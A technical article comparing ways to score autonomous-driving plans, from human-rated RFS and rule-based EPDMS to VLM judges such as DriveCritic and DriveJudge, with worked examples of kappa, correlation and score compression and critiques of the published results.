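Because the minimum score is 4, the scores don't show how bad the worst plans are. A plan gets 4 if it turns right where every rated trajectory turns left, or if it closely follows a trajectory to which raters gave 1 point. A sensible plan that differs from all three rated trajectories can also get 4. The deductions are also fairly mild. A trajectory with one near miss could still get 8 points, the same as a trajectory that brakes needlessly once and makes one unnecessary lane change.

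In the supplement to their paper, Xu and colleagues checked RFS against a simulator. They made the car follow the rated trajectories while the surrounding traffic reacted. RFS picked the same best trajectory as the closed-loop measures 82% of the time, against 51% for ADE. This is good evidence for the human ratings. But the car followed only rated trajectories, so the experiment doesn't show how well the distance formula scores plans that nobody rated.

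Waymo ranks entries to its public challenge by RFS. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes the final score as the mean of eleven per-category scores, so a category with few clips counts as much as one with many. Published scores are close together. The six methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail score between 7.54 and 7.99, and *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.08. Across 19 submissions, ADE and RFS were only mildly related, and one entry with one of the best ADEs had a lower RFS than most.

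RFS can score a plan only if people have already rated trajectories for that clip, so it works as a benchmark but not for searching a fleet's new driving.

### EPDMS and its fixed rules

Rule-based metrics need no raters. The one that researchers use most is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* gives its current formula. It multiplies four penalty terms together, then multiplies the result by a weighted average:

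EPDMS = (collision × drivable area × direction × traffic light) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort A + 2 × comfort B) / 16

Every term lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for full compliance. A car that leaves the drivable area or runs a red light gets 0 for that term, which makes the whole score 0. The collision and direction terms can also be ½. Failing a rule in the weighted average lowers the score much less. Lane keeping, for example, can lower it by at most 2/16, or 0.125.

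*DriveCritic* explains two of the terms. Lane keeping is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, would cover, capped at 1. Neither definition accounts for why the driver made a choice. As a result, trained human drivers averaged only 0.90 and 0.92 on two parts of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving.

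The current version addresses this problem with a filter that ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene. *DriveStack-VLA* (2026) reports that human drivers score 90.3 out of 100 without the filter and 94.5 with it. Most of the remaining gap to 100 comes from the progress score.

The filter helps with the stopped van only if the recorded driver also went round it. If that driver waited, a plan that goes round still loses points, so EPDMS still depends partly on a single recording, as ADE does. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* also acknowledges that the filter could remove penalties for real mistakes, since human driving isn't always safe.

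Small differences in the software can also change scores. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after a correction to the filter, and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* warns that even a newer version of a numerical library can change the result. EPDMS figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

EPDMS correlated well with closed-loop scores across the 83 planners, which is some evidence that it measures something useful. However, that comparison left out the traffic-light and lane-keeping terms and one of the comfort terms because the closed-loop simulator didn't support them, so it doesn't test the lane-keeping rule.

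Fixed rules also depend on exact positions for everything on the road. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds, which is hard to represent as objects with positions and future paths. They add that rules penalise a car for leaving the road even when it does so to avoid a crash.

### The stopped van, scored twice

For the van in the earlier example, we can compare a plan that edges over the line and passes with one that waits in its lane. Neither hits anything, so the penalty terms are all 1 and the score depends only on the average. This version uses four rules with equal weights to keep the arithmetic simple.

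| Rule | Nudging out | Waiting in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | 1 | 1 |
| Progress | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all four | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Average without lane keeping | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Waiting scores much higher than nudging out when all four rules apply, but nudging out scores higher without the lane-keeping rule. The driving is the same in both cases, so which option is judged better depends entirely on whether the lane-keeping rule should apply.

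The real EPDMS weights give the same reversal. With lane keeping included, nudging out scores 0.86 and waiting scores 0.91. Without it, nudging out scores 0.98 and waiting scores 0.89. In practice EPDMS could score the nudge much lower, because driving partly in the oncoming lane can also trigger the direction penalty and halve the whole score.

Switching off the lane-keeping rule is right only if the van is parked. If the van is the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, waiting is correct, and the other plan would take the car past the queue on the wrong side of the road. With no oncoming traffic, time to collision is still 1, and an evaluator with the rule switched off still scores the illegal plan higher, by 0.98 to 0.90. Researchers have mostly turned to VLMs to tell the two situations apart.

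### Choosing the better of two plans

*DriveCritic* (October 2025) uses a VLM to compare plans. Its researchers chose comparison because they saw no accepted scale for weighing a small lane deviation against progress, while a person can usually say which of two plans is better.

The researchers built 5,730 pairs from NAVSIM, each containing the human driver's trajectory and one from a fixed library. In 3,289 pairs, one trajectory stays in its lane and the other makes more progress. They included pairs in which the human stays in lane and the library trajectory doesn't, to stop a model from learning that leaving the lane is always right. In the other 2,441 pairs, the trajectories differ mainly in progress, and the library trajectory is always the faster one.

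The main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs, so "human preference" here means one expert's preference. The training labels are weaker still, because the researchers assumed the human trajectory was better in every lane-keeping pair and had GPT-5 label the progress pairs.

The evaluator is an open VLM with 7 billion parameters. Its inputs are a stitched image from three front-facing cameras, an overhead map showing each plan, the car's speed, acceleration and driving command, and the EPDMS scores for progress and lane keeping. Training had two stages:

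1. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,100 pairs. GPT-5 received the preferred answer for each pair and wrote out reasoning that led to it, and the VLM learned to imitate this.
2. Reinforcement learning on the training pairs, with rewards for choosing the labelled plan and for following the required answer format.

Accuracy on the test pairs rose from 48.0% for the original VLM to 64.5% after the first stage and 76.0% after the second. Reinforcement learning without the first stage didn't help, and one such run reached 46.4%. GPT-5 without special training got 55.2%. EPDMS got 41.4%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, but the researchers had looked for scenes in which EPDMS penalized human drivers.

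The annotator preferred the human trajectory in 608 of the 663 lane-keeping pairs and 304 of the 503 progress pairs, or 912 of 1,166 in total. Always choosing the human trajectory would therefore be right 78% of the time, slightly more often than DriveCritic's 76%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since DriveCritic isn't told which trajectory is human and the researchers randomised the order. Still, a model could do well on this test by learning to recognise recorded human paths. Separate accuracies for the two kinds of pair would help show whether DriveCritic does this, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

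DriveCritic changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two plans. It also works from a single moment rather than a video, so it could misread a traffic light that is about to change.

### Asking a VLM for a score

A developer with millions of clips needs a score for each one, and a VLM can produce that directly. Sun and colleagues tested this approach by showing general-purpose VLMs a short video with the car's path drawn on it and an overhead map beside it. They prompted the models for a description, a reason and a number from 0 (unreasonable or unsafe) to 1 (completely reasonable).

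The main worry is spatial precision. A VLM may recognise that the car is passing a van but misjudge whether it left 60 centimetres or 10. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error on 5,000 samples from NAVSIM's test set. Six open VLMs with 2 to 8 billion parameters, not trained for this task, judged collisions correctly only 30% to 64% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then trained their own VLM, which has just 1 billion parameters, to score trajectories on seven dimensions, including legality and whether the car follows its navigation command. Because ordinary datasets contain little bad driving, they added alternative trajectories for the same scenes, including some in which the car collides or leaves the road. They also trained the model to match the internal features of a separate model of 3D geometry.

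This raised accuracy a great deal, to 80.6% for collisions and 81.2% for staying in the drivable area. But about one collision verdict in five was still wrong, whereas a formula can check for a collision almost perfectly if it has accurate positions.

The same model scored 97.6% on legality, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the labels came from a larger VLM, which was given images with the trajectory and any trouble spots marked. The labelling procedure that Chen and colleagues describe includes no human check. If the larger model misread a traffic light and the smaller one made the same mistake, the smaller model's answer would be counted as correct.

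### Letting a VLM decide which rules count

In DriveJudge, which Sun and colleagues published in June 2026, the VLM only chooses the rules, and ordinary code calculates whether the car complied with them.

The VLM receives four frames, each with a front camera view and an overhead map. It then labels seven criteria "Useful" or "Questionable": lane keeping, driving direction, drivable area, time to collision, collision, progress and comfort. Each label becomes a gate, g, which is 1 if the rule counts and 0 if it doesn't. With s for a rule's score and w for its weight, the final score is

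score = product of (g × s + 1 − g) over the penalties × sum of (g × w × s) / sum of (g × w) over the other rules

The penalties are collision, drivable area and direction. When a penalty's gate is 1, its factor is s. When the gate is 0, the factor is 1, so the penalty has no effect. In the weighted average, a gate of 0 removes the rule from both the numerator and the denominator, which is how the two van plans reached 0.98 and 0.90.

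A gate switches a rule fully on or off, so it can't account for how long a car breaks the rule. In one failure in the NVIDIA dataset, a car stays in the oncoming lane for too long. If the VLM identifies a legitimate reason to cross the line and switches off the lane-keeping and direction rules, a car that stays on the wrong side can get the same score as one that crosses briefly, unless another rule distinguishes them.

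#### How DriveJudge treats collisions

According to the prompt, the collision and time-to-collision rules "should always be critical" when other road users or obstacles are visible, but the formula doesn't enforce this. Both rules have gates like the others, so collisions count only if the VLM marks these rules as useful.

Suppose a plan clips the van's open door. Its collision score is 0, which makes its total 0. If the VLM wrongly switched off the collision and time-to-collision rules, only the comfort (1) and progress (0.95) scores from the simplified example would remain, and the plan would score about 0.98. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the VLM switches these rules off. A developer could remove the risk by fixing the gates for both rules at 1, but false collisions caused by faulty position data would then count in full.

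#### Two training stages

Sun and colleagues derived the gate labels from human verdicts on whether the driving in each clip was reasonable, instead of labelling the gates by hand. They set a rule's gate label to "off" if people called the clip reasonable but the rule gave it a low score, and to "on" otherwise. The cut-off for a low score ranged from 0.4 for drivable area to 0.9 for collision and time to collision. The VLM first learned these labels through supervised fine-tuning.

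The method labels every gate as on for a clip that people judged unreasonable, even if the scene would normally justify ignoring a rule. Two cars passing the same van could therefore have different gate labels because one drove well and the other badly. The prompt tells the VLM to consider only whether each rule is useful, but the labels also reward it for guessing the verdict. That may improve accuracy, but it makes the gates less trustworthy as an explanation of the score.

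The labels can't make up for missing rules either. Even when the gates were built from the human verdicts, the scores agreed with people on only 93.8% of clips. The dataset gives running a red light as an example of unreasonable driving, but DriveJudge's seven rules don't include EPDMS's traffic-light term, so a car that ran a red light smoothly, in its lane and with nobody nearby, could get full marks.

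The second stage is reinforcement learning on pairs from the DriveCritic dataset. The VLM gets a reward when its gates give the preferred trajectory the higher score. Seven rules give 128 combinations of gates, and training samples eight answers at a time to find better ones.

### Comparing the methods on the same clips

Sun and colleagues tested several evaluators on 1,083 samples from their labelled dataset. People had judged 23.3% of these samples unreasonable, a higher share than in the full dataset.

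Their main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, random scores give an AUC of 50. They also report average precision, the ranked-list measure from the novelty study, here with the lowest-scoring clips ranked first and failures as the clips to find. Random scores give an average precision of 23.3. Accuracy below is the share of clips judged correctly when any score above 0.7 counts as a pass.

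| Evaluator | AUC | Average precision for failures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing every clip | 50.0 | 23.3 | 76.7 |
| EPDMS | 57.7 | 26.3 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1, direct score | 56.6 | 26.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.4, direct score | 48.6 | 23.7 | 76.7 |
| Trained classifier without a VLM | 58.4 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| DriveJudge-8B | 78.9 | 59.0 | 80.9 |

Accuracy alone is misleading. An evaluator that passed every clip would match GPT-5.4's accuracy of 76.7%, because 76.7% of the clips are reasonable. GPT-5.4's accuracy looks respectable next to that of EPDMS, even though its AUC of 48.6 shows that its scores didn't separate good driving from bad at all.

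DriveJudge is clearly the best of these. Its accuracy peaks at 84.0% with a stricter threshold of 0.9, so 16% of its verdicts are wrong, whereas passing every clip would be wrong 23.3% of the time. Its AUC of 78.9 means it ranks a failure above a reasonable clip about one time in five, which is a lot for a safety check.

#### Why EPDMS does so badly

The choice of clips put EPDMS at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues searched for human driving that received low rule-based scores, then asked people to judge whether it was reasonable. The people judged most of it reasonable. The search left out ordinary clips that would score well with both the rules and people, so the test concentrates on cases where EPDMS is likely to be wrong. The human filter can't correct for this because the driver being scored is the human, so the filter would discard every violation.

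This was a reasonable way to find hard cases, and an evaluator that handles them is useful. But the 57.7 doesn't measure how EPDMS performs on ordinary traffic, where the 21-point gap would probably be smaller. DriveJudge's score is also specific to these clips, because it trained on clips selected in the same way and all the failures are by human drivers. Driving software may fail in other ways, such as stopping abruptly for a plastic bag.

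#### Where the improvement comes from

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These tests used the smaller DriveJudge, with 2 billion parameters.

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| VLM gives a score, untrained | 50.1 |
| VLM chooses rules, untrained | 56.1 |
| VLM gives a score, trained | 68.7 |
| VLM chooses rules, trained | 78.0 |

Choosing rules beats direct scoring by 6 points before training and 9 points after, but training makes the larger difference. When the untrained VLM chose the rules, it did slightly worse than EPDMS, which uses all of them, so a developer can't rely on an off-the-shelf VLM to choose which rules to ignore. The VLM matters too, since a simple classifier trained on the same gate labels reached only 55.1.

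The overhead map also helps. Without it, the untrained version fell from 56.1 to 52.4.

#### A second test with a lopsided set of pairs

DriveJudge-8B chose the preferred trajectory in 82.8% of DriveCritic's test pairs, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS. The smaller DriveJudge reached only 58.8% with supervised fine-tuning alone and 80.6% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of its skill on this task came from training on pairs from the same dataset.

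Sun and colleagues first removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs because they found the preference ambiguous, for example when one car crept forward and the other stood still. The published counts suggest that this removed only pairs in which the annotator preferred the human trajectory, which changed the balance of the test. The original set had 912 such pairs. Displacement error always picks the human trajectory, and it was right on 70.5% of the remaining 862 pairs, so 608 such pairs were left. If the other labels stayed the same, this drop of 304 accounts for every removed pair.

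The annotator had preferred the slower human driver in exactly 304 progress pairs, the same number that disappeared. If those are the missing pairs, the annotator preferred the faster plan in every remaining progress pair. EPDMS always favours the faster plan when nothing else differs, which would explain why its accuracy rose from 41.4% to 56.5%. The test would then show little about whether an evaluator can recognise when a driver is right to go slower.

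### What happens to the scores of current driving systems

Sun and colleagues also used DriveJudge to rescore eight versions of recent driving systems on navtest, NAVSIM's standard test set. The versions scored from 0.818 to 0.865 on EPDMS and from 0.882 to 0.924 on DriveJudge. The researchers conclude that the systems drive better than their EPDMS scores indicate and that navtest may be close to saturation.

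The higher scores are weak evidence for the first conclusion. Removing rules that a system has broken raises its score whether or not the VLM was right to remove them, and nobody checked these particular verdicts against human ones. The VLM also barely changed the ranking of the eight versions. Only the third and fourth swapped places, and their DriveJudge scores were just 0.001 apart.

Saturation on navtest doesn't mean that driving is nearly solved either. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* advises against reporting EPDMS on navtest and offers a harder test, navhard, which adds synthetic views generated by the paper's own method. ZTRS, which ranked first on navtest under both metrics, scored 48.1 out of 100 on the navhard leaderboard in March 2026. PDM-Closed led with 56.6. It had access to the true positions of other road users, and it automatically got full marks for progress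 because EPDMS measures progress against PDM-Closed itself.

DriveJudge has no published results on navhard or in closed-loop simulation. Sun and colleagues name the lack of closed-loop tests as a main limitation, so we don't know how well the VLM would choose rules after a system's own mistakes have taken the car somewhere no human driver went.

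## Checking an evaluator against human judgement

Before relying on an evaluator, a developer has to compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the same clips. The developer collects clips that include enough bad driving, has several people label them, measures how often those people agree, and then measures how often the evaluator agrees with them. Published tests often don't measure agreement between the human labelers, and some use another model's labels instead of human ones.

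### Collecting enough failures

Bad driving is rare, so a random sample may contain too little of it to test an evaluator well. If 2% of clips are failures, a sample of 500 has about 10. An evaluator that catches nine of them seems to catch 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. Catching 90 out of 100 failures narrows the interval to between 82% and 95%, but the developer would have to label about 5,000 random clips to find that many.

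People can find failures with less labelling by choosing clips that are more likely to contain them, such as those with hard braking. The evaluator under test must not choose the clips. If people label only the clips that it scored low, the failures it missed never enter the test set, and it seems to catch every failure.

Adding failures to the test set also makes the evaluator's alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of good clips. If half the clips in the test set are failures, 90% of its alarms are correct. In a fleet where 1% of clips are failures, only about 8% are correct, because most of the alarms come from the far larger number of good clips.

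A test set that contains only failures can't show how often an evaluator raises false alarms. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, built DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips that all show a hazardous or unusual event. When asked whether each clip showed such an event, GPT-5 said yes 97.8% of the time, but a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. The researchers therefore also asked for an explanation, and GPT-5's explanation matched the reference description for only 46.5% of the clips. On average, the models scored 55 percentage points lower on explaining events than on detecting them.

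### Measuring how well people agree

Reviewers should label the clips separately, without seeing the evaluator's verdict. They also need instructions on awkward questions, such as whether a very close pass is a failure if nobody was hurt.

Suppose two reviewers watch 200 clips. Both fail the same 20, both pass the same 160, and each fails 10 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the clips, but mostly on clips of ordinary driving. Of the 30 clips that the first reviewer failed, the second failed only 20.

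Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here each reviewer fails 15% of the clips, so they would agree by chance on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, of them. They actually agree on 90%, so their kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61. An evaluator that passes every clip always has a kappa of 0, even though this baseline was 76.7% accurate in the DriveJudge test.

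The kappa between the reviewers is the natural standard for the evaluator. If the evaluator also reaches about 0.61 with each reviewer, it agrees with them roughly as well as they agree with each other. It may still make different mistakes, so someone has to look at the clips where it differs from both reviewers.

*DriveCritic* has no measure of how often human experts agree with each other, because its test labels came from one expert. The model matched that expert on 76% of pairs. That is nearly as good as a person if a second expert would have matched the first on 78%, but far worse if the second would have matched on 95%.

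AI researchers commonly use three to five raters per item. A study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, found that this is often too few to compare models reliably. The researchers simulated thousands of ways to divide a labelling budget, using rating data on toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensiveness. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. When only the majority verdict mattered, labelling more items with a few raters each worked better.

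Driving wasn't among the subjects, but developers face the same choice. They should label many clips to estimate how often an evaluator matches the majority, but they need many people to watch the same few clips to learn whether people are divided about close passes.

Disputed clips should stay in the test set, with their results reported separately, because an evaluator has to score such clips in use. When Sun and colleagues removed the pairs they found ambiguous from DriveCritic's test set, they also changed the mix of pair types in it.

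### Correlation, weighted kappa, precision and recall

Many evaluators give a score, often from 1 to 5, instead of a pass or a fail. The usual way to compare these scores with human scores is Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line. It is 1 when they fit a rising line exactly, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when they fit a falling line exactly. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the scores' ranks. Neither changes if all the evaluator's scores move closer to 3 by the same proportion.

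Plain kappa can be applied to whole-number scores, but it treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when people gave a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each difference by its square, so a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference for the real pairs) / (average squared difference for all possible pairs)

The fraction's denominator pairs every evaluator score with every human score, which shows how far apart the scores would be by chance.

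Precision and recall measure how well the evaluator detects failures. Precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that it flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

In this invented example, people and two evaluators score ten clips, and a score of 2 or less is a failure.

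| Clip | People | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 3 |

Evaluator A's scores all round to 3. They still tend to rise with the human scores, so it has the better correlation, although it misses every failure:

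| Measure | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Plain kappa, rounded scores | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted kappa, rounded scores | 0 | 0.76 |
| Recall on failures | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Precision on failures | No alarms | 4 of 5 |

For B, the average squared difference is 0.9 for the real pairs and 3.7 for all possible pairs, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 0.9/3.7, or 0.76. Its plain kappa is much lower because only four of its ten scores match exactly.

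Squeezing scores into a narrow band like this is called score compression, and it can sometimes be repaired. If the developer counts anything below 2.95 as a failure, Evaluator A catches all four failures with no false alarms. But its scores for clips 3 and 5 are only 0.1 apart, so this works only if A's scores hardly vary from one run to the next.

### DiffuJudge-AV

Score compression appeared in a small 2026 project by one developer. *DiffuJudge-AV*, the project's article in Towards Data Science, describes tests of five evaluator set-ups on Wayve's LingoQA benchmark. Each evaluator received a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and scored that answer from 1 to 5. The sample had 200 clips, but the set-ups that used images ran on only 100.

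| Set-up | Pearson correlation | Weighted kappa | Average error | F1 on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, text only | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Three open models, text only | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Claude, three frames | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.05 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one frame | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| InternVL2-8B, one frame | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Text-only Claude gave about 80% of the answers a 3, and all its scores fell between 1.3 and 3.5. It caught 2% of the failures (answers with a reference score of 2 or less). Its precision was 100%, but it caught so few failures in the 200 clips that this figure is based on at most four flagged answers.

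When given three frames from the clip, Claude used the whole scale. Its recall on failures rose to 94%, but its precision was 45%, so more than half of its alarms were false. Correlation and average error both got worse, so a developer who looked only at those two measures would have chosen the other version, which missed nearly all the failures.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored best on most measures, but its reported F1 of 0.71 doesn't match its reported precision of 0.43 and recall of 1.00, which imply an F1 of about 0.60. With perfect recall, an F1 of 0.71 would require a precision of about 0.55. The F1 scores for both versions of Claude match their reported precision and recall to within rounding. With an F1 of 0.60, Qwen would be level with Claude using frames on this measure, though still well ahead on weighted kappa.

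#### Seven ways to disturb the evaluator

Language models can change their scores for reasons unrelated to the answer. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's guidance lists several such biases, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order of options. Google also warns that these evaluators can miss unsafe outputs and may favour answers from related models.

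The DiffuJudge-AV project tried seven kinds of disturbance:

- swapping the order of the options
- rewording the scoring instructions
- reordering the criteria
- changing the score labels from 1–5 to I–V or A–E
- raising the temperature, which makes the model's output more random
- changing the examples in the prompt
- shuffling the video frames

Running each prompt variation three times, plus the original prompt, gave 22 scores per answer. Shuffling the frames could affect only Claude with three frames, because the other set-ups had one frame or none.

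Text-only Claude's scores shifted by about 0.4 points on average when the developer reworded the instructions, reordered the criteria, changed the labels or raised the temperature. That is a large shift for scores that span only 2.2 points, so moving the pass mark would be a risky fix. The three open text models' scores were more stable, with a largest average shift of 0.15. Qwen's scores shifted by 0.44 when the score labels changed, but a developer can avoid this by always using the same labels.

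The project also ran Qwen with five random seeds. At a temperature of 0.6, a typical answer's scores had a standard deviation of 0.40. At a temperature of zero, the standard deviation was 0.15 or less for 95% of the answers. Setting the temperature to zero therefore makes the scores repeatable, but they can still be wrong.

The project treats each score as the true score plus random noise, and corrects it with Tweedie's formula:

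corrected score = observed score + noise variance × slope of the log density of the scores

The density is high where many of the 22 scores fall, so the correction moves a stray score towards the cluster. If most scores for an answer are near 2 and one is 2.6, the 2.6 moves down. But if an answer deserves a 1 and all 22 scores are close to 3, the corrected score will also be close to 3, so noise correction can't undo score compression. The article doesn't compare results with and without the correction, so there is no evidence that it helped.

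#### Intervals too wide to use

The project also used conformal prediction to put a 90% interval around each score, with the width set from errors on other labelled examples. The article reports intervals for three of the five set-ups, but not for Qwen.

| Set-up | Test items | Intervals containing the reference score | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, text only | 80 | 95% | 4.51 points |
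| Three open models, text only | 80 | 100% | 4.50 points |
| Claude, three frames | 20 | 100% | 3.50 points |

The intervals met their 90% target mainly by being very wide. A scale from 1 to 5 spans only four points, so an interval 4.5 points wide could cover all of it. The article doesn't explain how the average width exceeded four. Even a 3.5-point interval could run from 1 to 4.5, which includes both a clear failure and a nearly perfect answer. A developer could fail an item automatically only if its whole interval lay at 2 or below, and most of these intervals are far too wide for that. The project planned to send uncertain cases to people, who would therefore have to check nearly everything.

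The last result is also based on only 20 items. If the true coverage were 90%, all 20 intervals would contain the reference score about 12% of the time.

The spread of an answer's scores only weakly predicted errors. The correlation between spread and error was strongest for Qwen, at 0.26, which means that spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in Qwen's error.

#### Reference labels from a classifier

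The reference scores in this test came from Lingo-Judge, Wayve's text classifier, and no person scored the answers. According to *V3LMA* (2025), each question has two reference answers, and the higher of the two Lingo-Judge scores counts.

Lingo-Judge is a reasonable substitute for human judgement for some purposes. *LingoQA* (2023) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between Lingo-Judge's scores and human evaluations. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the classifier catches failures, as Evaluator A showed. *LingoQA* also acknowledges as a limitation that Wayve's researchers tuned the classifier to their own annotators' answer style. *AutoDrive-QA* (2025) warns that it can overfit to particular styles, so it may mark down a correct answer that is worded unusually. The DiffuJudge-AV project kept only Lingo-Judge's high-confidence scores, which probably removed many of the harder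 answers.

These labels also undermine the explanation in Towards Data Science that Claude improved because the frames gave it evidence a text-only evaluator lacks. Lingo-Judge doesn't use the video either, so the text contained the information needed to match its scores. The three open text-only models reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, higher than Claude's 0.63 with frames. The frames may have changed how Claude used the scale without giving it any information it needed.

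The labels could even make a VLM evaluator's correct score count as an error, for example if the reference answer omits a parked car that the VLM detects in the frame.

The project shows convincingly that correlation can hide a useless evaluator. It is much weaker evidence that Qwen is a good one.

### High agreement on an easier task

Other studies did compare evaluators with people and found high agreement. To choose an automatic grader for the free-text answers in DashBench, Manalu and colleagues compared three candidates with a human panel, using 100 clips and answers from five models. DeepSeek-V3 had an average kappa of 0.96, Llama 3.1 had 0.85 and a group of three cheaper models had 0.54. The group accepted an answer if any member did, which made it lenient and may explain its low score.

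A kappa of 0.96 is very high. If about a third of the answers were correct, DeepSeek-V3 and the panel would have disagreed on only about two in every 100.

However, at this stage the panel and DeepSeek-V3 compared a model's answer with a reference description, rather than with the video, and decided whether the two described the same event. People had already done the difficult work of establishing what each clip showed. OpenAI's o3 drafted each description from three frames and the name of the event, a person corrected it against the full set of frames, and three others all had to approve it. The researchers also left out clips in which the event wasn't clear from 16 frames. A text model doesn't need to understand traffic to reject an answer about a pedestrian when the description is of a truck cutting across two lanes.

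When the panel's three members disagreed on an answer, they discussed it and settled on one verdict. This gives cleaner labels, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed at first, so there is no human kappa to compare with the 0.96.

*An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader, GLM-4.7, on answers to more open questions, such as what would have happened if the car had accelerated instead of slowing down. Three researchers with backgrounds in driving and traffic safety scored 100 answers from 0 to 10, without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had scored them. On average, the grader's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the researchers' scores and differed from them by 1.22 points.

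This correlation is lower than the agreement in DashBench, as expected for questions without a single right answer, though a correlation and a kappa aren't directly comparable. Some of the correlation may also come from the grader telling strong models from weak ones, since average scores on these questions ranged from 0.36 or lower to 4.93 or higher. The study doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other or how many unsafe answers the grader caught.

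When a good reference answer exists, images may not help a grader. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that a text-only model with reference answers matched human preferences better than a VLM given the images. The VLM often failed to reply in the required format and couldn't make good use of examples. VLMs have improved a lot since then, but the finding fits the DiffuJudge-AV results, in which text was enough to reproduce most of the labels.

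Judging driving is harder than grading text because nobody has written down the right answer beforehand. People answered 96.6% of LingoQA's questions truthfully, so most of the questions seem to have a clear answer, but careful drivers could disagree about whether 60 centimetres is enough room beside a van door. An evaluator has to estimate the gap from the video and then decide whether it was acceptable. A kappa from grading text doesn't measure either skill.

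### Answering without the images

A VLM can also agree with the reference labels without using the images. In 2025, Xie, Kong and colleagues tested this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 VLMs questions about driving scenes with clean images, with images degraded by effects such as fog or motion blur, and with no images. GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100, using detailed instructions for each type of question.

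| Task | GPT-4o, images | GPT-4o, no images | Qwen2-VL-72B, images | Qwen2-VL-72B, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 | 36.5 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| Prediction | 51.3 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 5.6 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 73.2 | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| Behaviour | 45.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 39.5 |

GPT-4o scored about as well without the images as with them on all four tasks. But Qwen2-VL-72B scored lower on every task without them, and its prediction score fell almost to zero.

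The questions contain strong clues to their answers. One question states an object's position in the image and asks whether the object is going ahead, turning left or turning right. Without the image, a VLM reasoned that an object near the centre was probably a vehicle on the road and most likely going ahead. "Going Ahead" was the right answer to 78.6% of the behaviour questions in the dataset used to build DriveBench. The researchers rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but GPT-4o still scored slightly higher on behaviour without the images than with them.

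Degraded images affected people much more than GPT-4o. On the multiple-choice behaviour questions, people's average score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's score fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o may hardly have been using the images even before they were degraded, but a developer could easily mistake its small drop for robustness to bad weather.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may rely more on the images. DashBench provides some more recent evidence, although its tests always included them. When Manalu and colleagues asked GPT-5 what was unusual in a clip, its answer matched the reference 20.0% of the time. Changing only the wording of the prompt raised this to 46.5% on the same clips. The new prompt told GPT-5 to act as an expert in dashcam footage, decide whether there was an unusual or dangerous event, and explain why.

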